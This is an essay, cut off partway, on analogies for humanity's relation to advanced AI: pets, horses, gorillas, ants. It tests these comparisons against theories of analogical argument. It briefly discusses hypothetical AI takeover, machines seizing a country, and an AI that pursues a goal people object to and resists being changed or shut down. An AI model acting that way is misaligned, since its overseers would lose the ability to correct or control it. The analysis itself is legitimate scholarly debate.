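# Analogies for humans' position relative to advanced AI, and what they can establish

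## The comparisons and the question they are meant to answer

If artificial intelligence (AI) becomes much more capable than people, what will people do, what will they still decide and own, and how much will their interests count? Nobody has lived through such a change, so writers tend to compare it to a relationship their readers already know. They suggest that people will be to AI what gorillas are to people, what horses were to the engine, or what a baby is to its mother. The oldest of these comparisons dates from 1863. They point to very different futures, and a reader who meets only one can easily mistake it for the whole subject.

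Advanced AI here means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, and the term is used where the exact level makes no difference. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds human intellectual performance in virtually all domains, which is close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition in his 2014 book of that name. The mathematician I. J. Good had described a similar idea in 1965, writing of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the intellectual activities of any person. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a 1959 report in which Good expected that machines would take over the problems of science and that people would no longer need to work. Good's prediction answers the part of the question about work, but not who would own the machines or tell them what to do.

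Those open parts concern a group's status, which here means what it may decide, what it owns, and how far its interests count for others. Economic status concerns income and property. A retired couple living on dividends has plenty of it without working. Political status concerns decisions, and a foreign resident who works, pays tax and owns a house but cannot vote has less of it than her neighbours. Moral status is the degree to which a being's interests count morally for their own sake. Most people think a dog has some, because its pain matters whether or not anyone owns or likes it, even though it has no property or vote. People living alongside advanced AI can likewise have much of one kind of status and little of another, and "will we be all right?" is a poor question partly because it does not distinguish between the three.

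The question is no longer remote, because AI systems have begun to do skilled work in building AI. On 17 September 2026, the developer Anthropic said that its Claude models lead 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. The company used its own models to make the ratings behind this figure.

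### From Butler's horse and dog to the present

In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. He compared the development of machines, from the lever to the engines of the steamship Great Eastern, with the far slower development of plants and animals. Butler concluded that people were making their own successors and would one day be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

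Butler expected the machines to treat people fairly well. He argued that people depend on their horses, dogs, cattle and sheep, and on the whole treat them kindly. Machines would likewise depend on people to build, feed and repair them, and to turn their remains into new machines. People would therefore probably be better off under the machines than in their present wild state. The argument relies on this dependence, which Butler acknowledged would last only until machines could reproduce without help, a day he thought very distant. He nevertheless went on to call for "war to the death" and the destruction of every machine.

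The comparison appears again in Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). A character who writes a treatise against machines attributes it to his opponents, who are ready to accept the place of the horse and the dog because they expect to live well in it. He calls this "so dishonourable a future".

Butler did not believe any of this. In a letter to Charles Darwin (Darwin Correspondence Project, *From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*), he wrote that he had first developed the idea "for mere fun", then put it into the novel to show how a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible. His target was Joseph Butler's *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), which defends religion by its likeness to the course of nature. The first comparison in this family therefore began as a joke, and Butler reused it to satirize reasoning by analogy. This doesn't refute the argument about dependence,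 which rests on whether machines need people, but it makes Butler a bad example of a Victorian who foresaw advanced AI.

In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider offered a gentler biological comparison in "Man-Computer Symbiosis". He proposed a partnership in which people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. Even Licklider expected the partnership to be temporary. In a passage quoted by Muehlhauser, he allowed about five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it before machines alone could do much thinking of military importance, though he added that the fifteen might be ten or 500.

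The most famous line in the literature is about pets, and its history is uncertain. The journalist Brad Darrach visited AI laboratories for Life magazine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) reported his conversation with Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, about a computer in charge of a nation's economy or its nuclear defences. Once computers had control, Minsky reportedly said, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." People who repeat only the last sentence leave out this setting, in which being kept as pets is the good outcome of a disaster.

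Did Minsky stand by it? He disowned at least part of what Darrach printed. Muehlhauser gathered the testimony:

- The historian Pamela McCorduck records that Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations that Darrach attributed to him.
- Minsky later said that Darrach had "made up" another quotation in the article, the forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.
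- Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot of the title, said that many of the direct quotes were imaginary or completely out of context.

Darrach also misspelled Shakey, the robot's name, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and said the robot could roam the moon for months, though by a later historian's account it could barely get down a straight corridor. None of the denials that Muehlhauser reports specifically mentions the sentence about pets, and he would still like to find the text of the rebuttal. The line is therefore best described as attributed to Minsky. He certainly had the worry behind it. In 1984 he wrote that the slightest accident of careless design could lead very powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of ours.

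Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made the same comparison to dogs as Butler. In the early 1960s he had been relaxed about machines taking over, saying in remarks that Muehlhauser reproduces that the problem was a long way off, if it ever arose. Later, in an interview with Omni magazine, he said he could "visualize a time when we will be to robots what dogs are to humans". The remark circulates mostly second-hand. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, for example, gives it two conflicting readings. The headline presents it as a warning about superintelligent AI, but in the article Keumars Afifi-Sabet takes it as far from a doomsday scenario and finds companionship, loyalty and mutual love in it. Shannon's sentence supports neither reading over the other, because he gives no view of how dogs fare.

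By the 2010s the comparisons had become part of an argument about safety. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013) asked what will happen to people once they no longer steer the future. They answered by comparing people to chimpanzees, which are in no position to negotiate with humans. They also discussed two family comparisons that others had offered as consolation. The economist Robin Hanson had likened a conflict between people and machines to the ordinary rivalry between generations, in which the young end up with the resources and their values prevail. The roboticist Hans Moravec had called future robots our "mind children".

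Most of these were still in use in 2025 and 2026. By then the computer scientist Stuart Russell had named the animal comparison "the gorilla problem", and economists and bloggers were arguing over whether AI would displace workers as engines had displaced horses. The most prominent new comparison reversed the usual direction. In August 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and a Nobel laureate, cited a baby and its mother as the only model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

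### The main comparisons

Each comparison below gives people a role in a familiar relationship, and it works only if some feature of that relationship also holds between people and AI.

| Comparison | Role for people | Feature it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Gorillas | A species whose survival depends on what a more capable species does | Power |
| Ants | Creatures too slight to notice, which come to harm in passing | Power, with indifference |
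| Horses | Workers whose numbers and upkeep depend on demand for their labour | Usefulness |
| Conquered peoples | Former rulers of a territory who lose land and self-government to newcomers | Power |
| Retirees and shareholders | Owners who live on what others produce | Law |
| Babies | Dependants who get what they need from a stronger party that wants to give it | Care |
| Ancestors | An earlier generation that hands over to its descendants | Origin |
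| Builders | Makers whose purposes shape the thing they make | Origin |
| Pets | Dependants who live well or badly as the owner chooses | Care, at the discretion of power |

The last column matters more than the first, because similar comparisons can rest on different reasons. Butler, Minsky and Shannon all compared people with domestic animals, but Butler's animals are safe because their master needs them, while the pet in Minsky's reported remark is safe only because its owner happens to want one. Shannon gave no reason. If engineers built factories in which machines made and repaired machines without human help, Butler's argument would be much weaker, because it rests on usefulness. Those factories would hardly affect the hope of living as a pet, since people don't keep pets for their labour.

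No single comparison covers every aspect of status. The horse comparison is about economic status and has almost nothing to do with who governs. Retirees and shareholders keep their property only while courts and police enforce their claims, so that economic comparison depends on a political assumption. The ant comparison is mainly about moral status, since a person who pours concrete over a nest usually bears the ants no ill will but gives their interests no weight. Two writers who disagree about whether people will be "like horses" or "like pensioners" can both be right, one about wages and the other about ownership.

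### Forecast, judgement and illustration

People put these comparisons to three uses, and Butler used his horse and dog for two of them within a decade. In The Press, the comparison is a forecast that machines will probably treat people well because they will need people. To argue against this forecast, one would need evidence about causes, such as proof that machines will stop needing people, or cases in which people neglected animals they depended on.

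In *Erewhon* the same comparison supports a judgement about what would be good or just. The writer of the treatise can accept that people kept by machines would eat well and live long, because his objection is that such a life is dishonourable. Statistics on the welfare of horses cannot refute that objection. To argue with him, one has to say what is valuable in a human life and whether a comfortable dependant can have it. The judgement can also be right even if the forecast is wrong, since an unlikely future can still be unjust.

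The third use is illustration. The speaker wants to make an abstract idea vivid, or to change how a listener feels about it, and offers no evidence that the future will resemble the picture. Moravec's "mind children" is close to this use. According to Muehlhauser and Bostrom, he expected robotic corporations to overrun humanity and take its resources, and thought the prospect might seem more attractive if people regarded the robots as their offspring. The phrase does not change what he expected to happen. Muehlhauser and Bostrom replied in the same terms, remarking that children who kill and cannibalise their parents are "not everyone's idea of a happy family dynamic". This is a fair criticism of the picture, but it does not affect the forecast. They needed a separate argument to judge whether the outcome would be acceptable, which was that even people willing to give way to a greater good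 would have to make sure that their successors did something more worthwhile than calculate the digits of pi.

Even a comparison meant only as an illustration may leave a listener with a belief about the odds that the speaker never defended. The pets line can easily have this effect. "They might decide to keep us" states only a possibility, and "if we're lucky" ranks that outcome above the alternatives without calling it good. The rest of the listener's impression comes from the word "pets", and depends on whether they think of a spaniel on a sofa or of an animal that its owner may have put down.

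## What an argument from analogy can prove

An argument from analogy uses a familiar case, which philosophers call the source, to draw a conclusion about a disputed case, called the target. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out the form as follows. The source resembles the target in certain ways and has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or one like it. A listener who hears people's future with AI compared to the life of a pet, pictures a spaniel and expects a comfortable future has made this kind of argument. The source is dogs and their owners, and the target is people and AI.

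The conclusion never follows from the form alone, and some analogies support their conclusions much better than others. An engineer can predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes, because similar equations govern both. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that it was "not unreasonable to think" the other planets might have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and some have moons. Both arguments fit the three lines, but only the engineer's supports its conclusion well enough to rely on.

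### Hume on distant cases

The classic objection comes from David Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion* (1779). Cleanthes argues that nature resembles a great machine and, since machines have human designers, must come from a mind somewhat like ours. Philo answers that evidence from analogy weakens as the cases grow less alike. If blood circulates in some people, we don't doubt that it circulates in others. Finding that it circulates in frogs and fishes gives us a strong presumption that it does in people, but not certainty. The inference from blood in animals to sap in plants is much weaker, and Philo adds that the people who made it turned out to be wrong. He concludes that the universe is so unlike a house that Cleanthes can only guess that it has a similar cause.

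Philo also objects to using human thought as the source of the analogy. Thought is one of many causes at work in nature, along with heat, cold and attraction, and he asks why "this little agitation of the brain" should be the model for everything. He suspects that we pick it because it is ours. He adds that the origin of the universe has no parallel in our experience. We infer a builder from a house because we have seen houses built, but nobody has seen a universe begin.

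In Hume's Dialogues, Cleanthes replies that a quibbler could raise the same objection to Copernicus, since nobody has other earths to watch in motion. Philo interrupts to say that we do have other earths. The moon and Venus turn, and Jupiter and Saturn have moons of their own. He calls these likenesses the only proofs of the Copernican system. So Philo, the sceptic, accepts an analogy when several observed cases of the same kind support it.

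Advanced AI, taken as a whole, looks more like Cleanthes's universe than like Copernicus's Earth, because nobody has seen a species build something more intelligent than itself. But some parts of the change have parallels. Employers have replaced workers with machines many times, and strong groups have dealt with weak ones throughout history. A comparison limited to one of these parts has a better chance of meeting Hume's standard than one meant to cover the whole future.

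### Hesse's columns and Bartha's tests

Counting likenesses is not a reliable way to measure how close two cases are. John Stuart Mill thought that if two things share nine of ten known properties, the chance that they share the next one is 0.9. But there is no agreed way to count properties, and the person who offers the analogy chooses which ones to list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the presentation "always partisan", with advocates pointing to the likenesses and critics to the differences. Many likenesses are also irrelevant. The philosopher Peter Achinstein noted that "has the same colour as", among swans, follows the same formal rules as "is congruent with", among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but this gives no reason to expect congruent lines to do so.

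In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), the philosopher Mary Hesse put the source and the target in two columns. She sorted the rows with terms borrowed from John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the features that both cases are known to have. The negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of features of the source that may or may not have a counterpart in the target, and the feature that the argument tries to establish is one of these. Samuel Butler's argument that machines would treat people well, because they would need them, looks like this:

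| | Horses and dogs under people | People under machines |
|---|---|---|
| Positive analogy | Owners need the animals' services | Machines need people to build, feed and repair them |
| Negative analogy | Animals did not make their owners | People make the machines |
| Neutral analogy | Owners notice when an animal is sick, and act on it | Unknown |
| Feature to be inferred | Owners on the whole treat the animals kindly | Machines will on the whole treat people kindly |

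The rows of the table show the likenesses. Hesse thought that an argument also needs a relation running down each column, and that this relation should be causal. A plausible one in Butler's source is that a farmer feeds and shelters a horse because a starved horse can't pull a plough. If owners were kind for some unrelated reason, the likeness in the top row would not support the conclusion.

Hesse also required that the two cases share observable properties, and that the target not be known to lack any property essential to how the source works. Physicists once reasoned about heat as if it were a fluid, with great success. The analogy failed Hesse's second requirement once they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

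Her conditions exclude some analogies that succeed and admit some that fail. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they attracted the fluid. His prediction was correct, although he knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this one. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher of science John Norton lists analogies that failed even though a causal link was present. Sound waves need air and water waves need water, so nineteenth-century physicists inferred that light waves also need a medium, which they called the ether. The idea lost support after Einstein introduced relativity. If we know the cause in the source, we know how the inference would work, but not whether the same cause operates in the target.

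Bartha's own account, from 2010, replaces the causal condition with two broader tests. "Prior association" requires a clear connection, within the source, between the shared features and the inferred one. "Potential for generalization" requires some reason to think that the same connection could hold in the target, so there must be no critical disanalogy, meaning a difference that bears on the conclusion. In his geometric example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, so one might conjecture that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Boxes differ from rectangles in many ways, but the only differences that matter are those that affect a step in the proof about rectangles. Testing an analogy therefore means stating the connection first, then looking for differences that would keep it from holding in the target.

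A similarity can weaken an argument from analogy when the shared trait counts against the conclusion. Biologists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars, which is also frozen. The argument is stronger for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago, even though it was warmer and therefore less like Antarctica, because cold works against life. Similarly, a trait that people and gorillas share might count against the conclusion someone wants to draw about people.

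Bartha distinguishes two senses of "plausible". In one, a claim has some degree of probability, and in the other, it deserves investigation. His tests for analogies aim at the second, weaker result. A comparison between AI and some older relationship can therefore pass both tests in full without establishing how probable its conclusion is.

Norton doubts that any general test of analogies will work. He thinks each good analogy depends on particular facts, including facts about the target. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and inferred that there were mountains. His inference was justified because light and shadow work the same way there as on Earth. In 1987 the computer scientists T. R. Davies and Stuart Russell, who later named the gorilla problem, described the ideal case. If we know that year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history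 determine what a used car is worth to a given buyer, then two cars that match on all of these must be worth the same to her. Researchers who test drugs on animals have no such list of everything that matters, and neither does anyone who wants to know how a more capable party will treat a less capable one.

### Predictions and demands for consistency

The points above apply to analogies used to argue how things are or will be. Trudy Govier (1989), in *Analogies and Missing Premises*, calls these inductive and distinguishes them from analogies used to argue that similar cases should be judged consistently. Campaigners use an inductive analogy when they argue that citizens can abolish war because slavery was abolished. Their argument depends on whether citizens' movements did end slavery, and on whether the institutions that sustain war are about as hard to reform as those that sustained slavery.

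Her other kind is the a priori analogy, in which the source can be invented. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a violinist who can live only while connected to another person's body. If that person has no duty to stay connected, she argued, then a pregnant woman has no duty to sustain a fetus, even if the fetus is a person. Pointing out that no violinist has ever been in this position doesn't answer the argument. A critic has to find a relevant difference between the two cases or reject the judgement about the violinist.

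Another of Govier's examples, from John Locke, can be applied to AI. A robber who holds a dagger to my throat and makes me sign away my estate gets no title to it, and Locke held that an unjust conqueror has no better title. If AI systems seized control of a country by force, Locke's reasoning would count against their right to rule it, but it gives no reason to think that such a seizure won't happen.

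Bruce Waller, in *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies*, adds a figurative kind, which may make something clearer but doesn't argue for anything. He also treats a priori analogies as deductions. Govier disagrees, partly because the general principle that a deduction needs is often more doubtful than the case it is meant to explain. Someone can feel sure about the violinist and have no idea how to state a rule about when we owe others our help. *Arguments by Analogy and What We Can Learn About Them from Aristotle* (2014) reports that Marcello Guarini tried to show in 2004 that Waller's reconstruction was unsubstantiated. Both sides keep judgements apart from predictions, which matters more for comparisons with AI than who is right.

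### Why a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever?

In 2024 Matthew Barnett, who writes about the future of AI, argued that most analogies in the debate over AI risk are misleading. He had collected ten, including Russell's superior aliens who come to be our slaves, Hinton's nuclear weapons and Norbert Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice. Barnett accepts that such comparisons can help explain an idea, but he objects that listeners take them for arguments, that speakers often mean them as arguments, and that they give the impression of a worked-out model of AI where none exists.

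Barnett also thinks that people choose analogies for effect. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had passed on a comparison she heard on an art podcast, that training an AI is like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could still tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asked why the animal should be a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. The chimpanzee can illustrate that a carefully raised creature *could* turn on its keeper. Showing that AI is *likely* to do so requires a reason to think that AI resembles the chimpanzee more than the dog, and Barnett saw no strong reason to think that. He pointed out that people who worry about AI are quick to find fault with cheerful comparisons, and he asked them to examine the chimpanzee comparison just as rigorously. Cotra herself, for example, had objected to likening AI to Google Maps, because programmers decided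 what Google Maps should do and wrote the code for it, and nobody makes modern AI that way.

Barnett identifies three uses for analogies: explaining a new concept, evoking a picture, and supplying an example from a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster calculates a frequency. He thinks analogies used in the first two ways are generally bad as arguments. The third use can produce evidence, but only after a deliberate search for all the relevant cases, including those that don't fit the analogy. For the claim that AI will keep people as pets, the search would have to include farm pigs, laboratory mice, stray dogs and wolves as well as pet spaniels.

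Barnett's critics replied that he was asking for direct evidence about systems that don't exist yet, which nobody can have. Barnett described his own expectations as a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", but this also depends on a choice to compare future systems to the chatbots of 2024. One critic thought that comparison was more dangerous than comparing AI to aliens, because people who make it may assume that familiar patterns will hold, while people who compare AI to aliens at least admit that they don't know what it will do. Barnett answered that "alien" is far from neutral, since it makes him think of a Hollywood invader bent on extermination.

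Another critic noticed that Barnett's sketch of the future, with AIs "born directly into our society" and befriending hundreds of millions of people, sounds like it describes children. Barnett replied that he had labelled it as a picture and not an argument. The most practical suggestion was that anyone who offers an analogy should also name a plausible rival and explain why the first fits better, or where AI belongs between the two.

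These replies would refute a proposal to ban analogies, but Barnett didn't make one. They don't refute his point about selection, and the advice to pair analogies more or less accepts it. His own remedy has a weakness, as one of the critics noticed, because people can always argue over what belongs in a reference class. For example, they could disagree about whether cases of "a more capable party dealing with a less capable one" include parents and infants, colonists and the people they colonized, or farmers and wheat. To settle this, they would first have to decide which similarities matter, which is what Hesse and Bartha were trying to work out.

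A year earlier, the computer scientist Boaz Barak had reached a similar view by examining popular metaphors one by one. In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023), he argues that no single metaphor captures everything essential about AI, and that the trouble often starts with one that is partly true. For example, the word "computer" once meant a person who did calculations for a living. The name was accurate for the machines that took over that job, but the loss of those jobs was a tiny part of how computers affected employment.

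Barak has two main doubts about describing AI as a new species that will stand to us as we stand to chimpanzees. First, intelligence and agency (having and pursuing one's own goals) evolved together in humans, but he sees no reason why they must occur together in machines. He expects that somebody will eventually build an AI that we can think of as an individual creature, but he doubts that most powerful AI systems will be like that. Second, he denies that intelligence is a single quantity on which one party outranks another. Even top mathematicians can't be ranked, because each can prove things that others can't. He therefore expected a long period in which people and AI would each be better at different things, though he accepted that AI might eventually become very strong in every dimension. His examples of AI making stupid mistakes come from the ChatGPT of 2023 and are now dated, but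 his advice to say "this aspect of AI is like X" instead of "AI is like X" doesn't depend on them.

### The horse as worker and the horse as partner

The conclusion of an analogy with horses depends heavily on which aspect is compared. Economists who worry about wages compare people to horses, because the number of working horses fell once engines could do their jobs. Jarrahi and Ahalt (2024), in *What Human-Horse Interactions may Teach us About Effective Human-AI Interactions*, compare AI to a horse and people to its rider. They draw on thousands of years of successful partnership between humans and horses and conclude that AI should complement people instead of replacing them.

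In the horse-and-rider analogy, the horse represents an AI system and the rider represents the human. A trained horse and rider can together complete a show-jumping course, which is far beyond a wild horse hopping over a stream. Training begins with taming, which corresponds to dealing with an AI system's harmful effects before anyone relies on it. Rider and horse then learn from each other's signals. A good rider lets the horse make some decisions, especially when it senses danger, but the reins represent human authority, and the human remains responsible.

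Much of this is sensible advice on designing present-day tools, but it is weaker as a forecast about advanced AI, and Bartha's first test shows where. A horse is far stronger than its rider, so strength can't explain why the rider holds the reins. Jarrahi and Ahalt give the explanation when they write that horses have a limited capacity for interpretation, while people can devise, carry out and revise plans. Advanced AI, by definition, would remove that difference. A rider whose horse planned better than she did might stay in control, but only because of some other arrangement.

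Horses can serve as an analogy for displacement or for partnership, and neither analogy refutes the other. Engines took over the hauling that people had bought most horses to do, but people still ride horses for sport. Someone who says that we, or AI, will be "like horses" therefore tells us almost nothing until they explain which similarity they mean.

### How far an analogy should move an opinion

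The following numbers are invented, purely to illustrate the reasoning. Suppose that someone is considering the claim that people will lose political control to advanced AI, and gives it odds of 1 to 4. That is a probability of 20%, one part in five. She then learns of a historical case, and judges that such evidence is twice as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, tells her to multiply her odds by that ratio:

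new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false)

With a ratio of 2, odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 2, a probability of 33%. A second, fully independent analogy of the same strength doubles the odds again to 1 to 1, or 50%.

It is hard to find analogies that are independent of each other. Suppose her first analogy was the fate of gorillas beside humans and her second is the fate of chimpanzees. If human technology and demand for land explain both, then anyone who knows about the gorillas already expects much the same for the chimpanzees, whether or not the claim about AI is true. The second ratio might then be 1.05 instead of 2, and her probability would rise only from 33% to about 34%. For the same reason, a list of ten animals that lost out to humans can be little more evidence than one of them alone.

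The same arithmetic shows why rival analogies and the way an analogy was chosen both matter. An independent case that is half as likely if the claim is true as if it is false would lower her odds of 1 to 2 back to 1 to 4. If a speaker could have found an animal to suit his conclusion whether or not it was true, hearing him name one has a likelihood ratio of about 1 and should leave her odds about the same.

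Even this version overstates what analogies can prove. Bayes' rule applies to new evidence, and most adults already know what has happened to gorillas, so comparing that history to AI gives them no new evidence. Some philosophers therefore use analogy at an earlier stage, to show that a hypothesis deserves a serious starting probability. On that view, her odds of 1 to 4 may already have come from thinking about gorillas, and if she then doubles them because of gorillas, she counts the analogy twice. To justify changing her odds, she needs to learn something new about AI or about the gorillas, such as why they declined.

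### Four questions for any comparison

Four questions bring most of this to bear on a particular comparison. Butler's horse and dog can show how they work.

1. Which feature of the source carries the inference? For Butler it is the owner's need for the animal's work.
2. Does AI share that feature? The machines of 1863 did need people. For advanced AI it is an open question, and the answer depends on what people can still do that the machines can't.
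3. Which difference would break the inference? Machines that could build and maintain other machines would have no such need, as Butler admitted.
4. What rival case points the other way? The working horse again, a few decades later, when its owners had bought tractors.

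## Gorillas, ants and other animals

Stuart Russell's gorilla problem fits into a few sentences, which *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of the modern gorilla accidentally started the line that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", and Russell does not want people to end up in the same position beside superintelligent machines. Most of the reasoning is left to the reader. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

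1. The survival of gorillas depends on what humans choose to do.
2. This is because humans are more intelligent, since gorillas are much the stronger animals.
3. Superintelligent machines would be more intelligent than humans.
4. No other difference between the two cases would stop greater intelligence from having the same effect.
5. Therefore the survival of humans would depend on what the machines choose to do.

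The conclusion is about dependence and doesn't establish what the machines would choose. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* uses the comparison to describe a worse case, in which a system is at least as smart as the smartest human in every domain, pursues a goal that almost everyone would object to, and won't let anyone change that goal or shut it down. The gorillas' situation is evidence for the danger of being outmatched, but not for the claims that an AI would have such a goal or resist being shut down. Those claims need separate arguments about how people build AI.

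### What has happened to gorillas

The first premise is well supported. The two subspecies of eastern gorilla, the mountain gorilla and Grauer's gorilla, have had very different recent histories. Senckenberg's *IUCN Green Status Assessment reveals uneven recovery for Eastern Gorillas* (2026) describes a review by more than 60 experts for the International Union for Conservation of Nature. The experts gave each subspecies a recovery score, with 100% meaning healthy populations throughout its native range.

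| | Mountain gorilla | Grauer's gorilla |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers now | More than 1,000 | Fewer than 7,000 |
| Recent trend | Up from fewer than 620 in the 1980s | Down about 60% in some 20 years |
| Recovery score | 25% | 15% |

Human protection explains much of the difference. Even among Grauer's gorillas, numbers stayed fairly steady in a few places where local communities and conservationists could work, including the Oku and Nkuba reserves in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The experts expected that if people stopped protecting the animals, Grauer's gorillas would decline rapidly and mountain gorillas could quickly lose their recent gains.

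*Extreme Conservation Leads to Recovery of the Virunga Mountain Gorillas* makes a more detailed comparison, using records from the Virunga volcanoes from 1967 to 2008. Some gorilla groups had ordinary protection, such as law enforcement against poachers, and shrank by 0.7% a year. Other groups were used to people. Each of these eventually had its own daytime guards, and vets treated the gorillas for snare wounds and lung disease. These groups grew by 4.1% a year. At these rates, the guarded groups would double in about 17 years and the others would halve in about a century. This was not a controlled experiment, and *Ecological drivers of helminth infection patterns in the Virunga Massif* notes that differences in vegetation may also affect growth. But both papers attribute almost all of the population's increase to the groups that are used to people.

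In Xinhua's *Uganda's mountain gorilla population grows amid conservation efforts* (2026), a Ugandan wildlife official says that preliminary results from a new census show further growth. He partly credits tourism, because communities near the forests receive a share of what visitors pay to see the gorillas and so have a reason to want them there. Mountain gorillas are therefore alive partly because people find them useful, a reason closer to Samuel Butler's argument about horses than to mercy.

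Mountain gorillas have fared about as well as any gorillas have, but they all live inside protected areas, and *Heterogeneity in patterns of helminth infections across populations of mountain gorillas* describes their room to spread as extremely limited because so many people live around them. The visitors who help pay for their protection can also give them fatal diseases. The people who guard the gorillas clearly give some weight to their interests, but the gorillas have no part in deciding the forest's boundaries.

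The second premise is weaker. Humans have always been more intelligent than gorillas, but the dramatic fall in the Virunga population came in the 1970s. The threats the experts list are farming, mining, lost habitat, armed conflict and disease. Most of these result from human intelligence, but that intelligence endangered gorillas only after a very long time, and with a large population and a lot of accumulated technology. An AI that was more intelligent than people but had no control over land, energy or factories would not yet have the power over us that we have over gorillas. How quickly it could gain that control depends on the AI and the people who deploy it.

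Humans have not been bad for every animal, either. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated the weight of all life on Earth, measured by the carbon it contains. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* reports their figures for large land mammals, including people and livestock. The total rose from about 0.04 billion tonnes of carbon before a wave of extinctions in the last ice age to about 0.17 billion now. *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* notes that the weight of wild mammals fell over the same period. The weight of people and livestock therefore grew by more than the total did, and must make up over three quarters of the present total.

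The earlier figure is uncertain, as Bar-On and colleagues warned. If there were more wild animals than they assumed, the total has grown less and wild animals have declined more. Either way, the mammals that did best alongside humans, by total weight, were the ones humans wanted to eat, milk or put to work. Weight is a poor measure of how well an animal lives, since a pig in a crowded shed adds as much to the total as a pig in a wood.

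Cattle, mountain gorillas and Grauer's gorillas all depend on human choices, which have affected each very differently. These cases support Russell's conclusion about dependence, but not a forecast of extinction or any other single outcome.

### Sparrows, bees and plankton

Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who set off to find an owl's egg or chick, hoping an owl will help them build nests and keep watch for the cat. One sparrow asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl, and the others answer that finding the egg will be hard enough. Bostrom doesn't reveal how the story ends, but the implied danger is that the owl will eat the sparrows.

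The legal scholar Kiel Brennan-Marquez thinks that this guess is too gloomy. He argues that even an AI whose goals conflict with ours would probably cooperate with us, avoid us or ignore us, because relations between species usually settle into one of three patterns:

- **Mutualism**, in which both sides gain. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander close to their young. The likely explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys make it easier for the wolves to catch rodents. Humans could wipe out bees, but need them to pollinate crops.
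- **Conflict avoidance**, in which fighting costs more than keeping away. Swimmers get out of the way of jellyfish, and nobody sets out to exterminate them.
- **Indifference**, which is the most common. Humans hardly ever think about plankton.

He imagines bees in 10,000 BC writing papers about the danger from *Homo sapiens*. They would have been right that there was some risk, but if they had understood pollination, they would also have seen why humans might want to keep them.

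Brennan-Marquez draws mostly on relationships that exist today, so the sample underrepresents species that humans wiped out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a powerful species meets 100 weaker ones, destroys 40 of them and lives alongside the rest. A naturalist who later looks only at living animals will find 60 relationships, none of which ended in extinction. To find the true extinction rate, she would also have to count the 40 extinct species. Brennan-Marquez does mention rainforest species that humans destroyed without caring about them either way, but treats such cases as a small share of the total.

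Adding the extinct species would not be enough, because most of the total consists of creatures like plankton, which compete with humans for very little. The relevant cases are those where the weaker party occupies something the stronger one wants, or can do it real harm. Humans hold nearly all the useful land and electricity on Earth and can currently switch AI systems off. If an advanced AI wanted those resources, or wanted to keep running, humans would be more like large animals on good farmland than like plankton. Humans are also the stronger species in most of his examples, so the cases are far from independent.

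Brennan-Marquez responds to the objection that AI might be far more powerful than any animal. He argues that more power makes it easier to destroy a rival, but also easier to avoid it or work with it, so he sees no reason for the odds to change. If divers had a device that killed any jellyfish that came near them, they would have even less reason to exterminate the rest. But he explains avoidance largely by the ability of weak groups to hit back, which makes destroying them harder and harder. A very large gap in power would remove most of that difficulty. That would leave mutualism, which lasts while the stronger party needs something from the weaker one, and indifference, which is safe for us only if the stronger party's projects don't interfere with us.

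So he is right that "stronger" doesn't imply "hostile", and that the owl is no more neutral a choice than the bee. But he hasn't shown that catastrophe from AI is unlikely, because the frequency he relies on comes from the wrong set of animals. His criticism also doesn't much weaken Bostrom's fable, since its main point is that the sparrows should work out how to tame an owl before they bring one home, whatever the odds that it would eat them.

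### Why nobody trades with ants

Comparisons of people to ants are also usually about indifference. When someone suggests that advanced AI might trade with us instead of killing us, others reply that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, examined this reply by asking why we don't.

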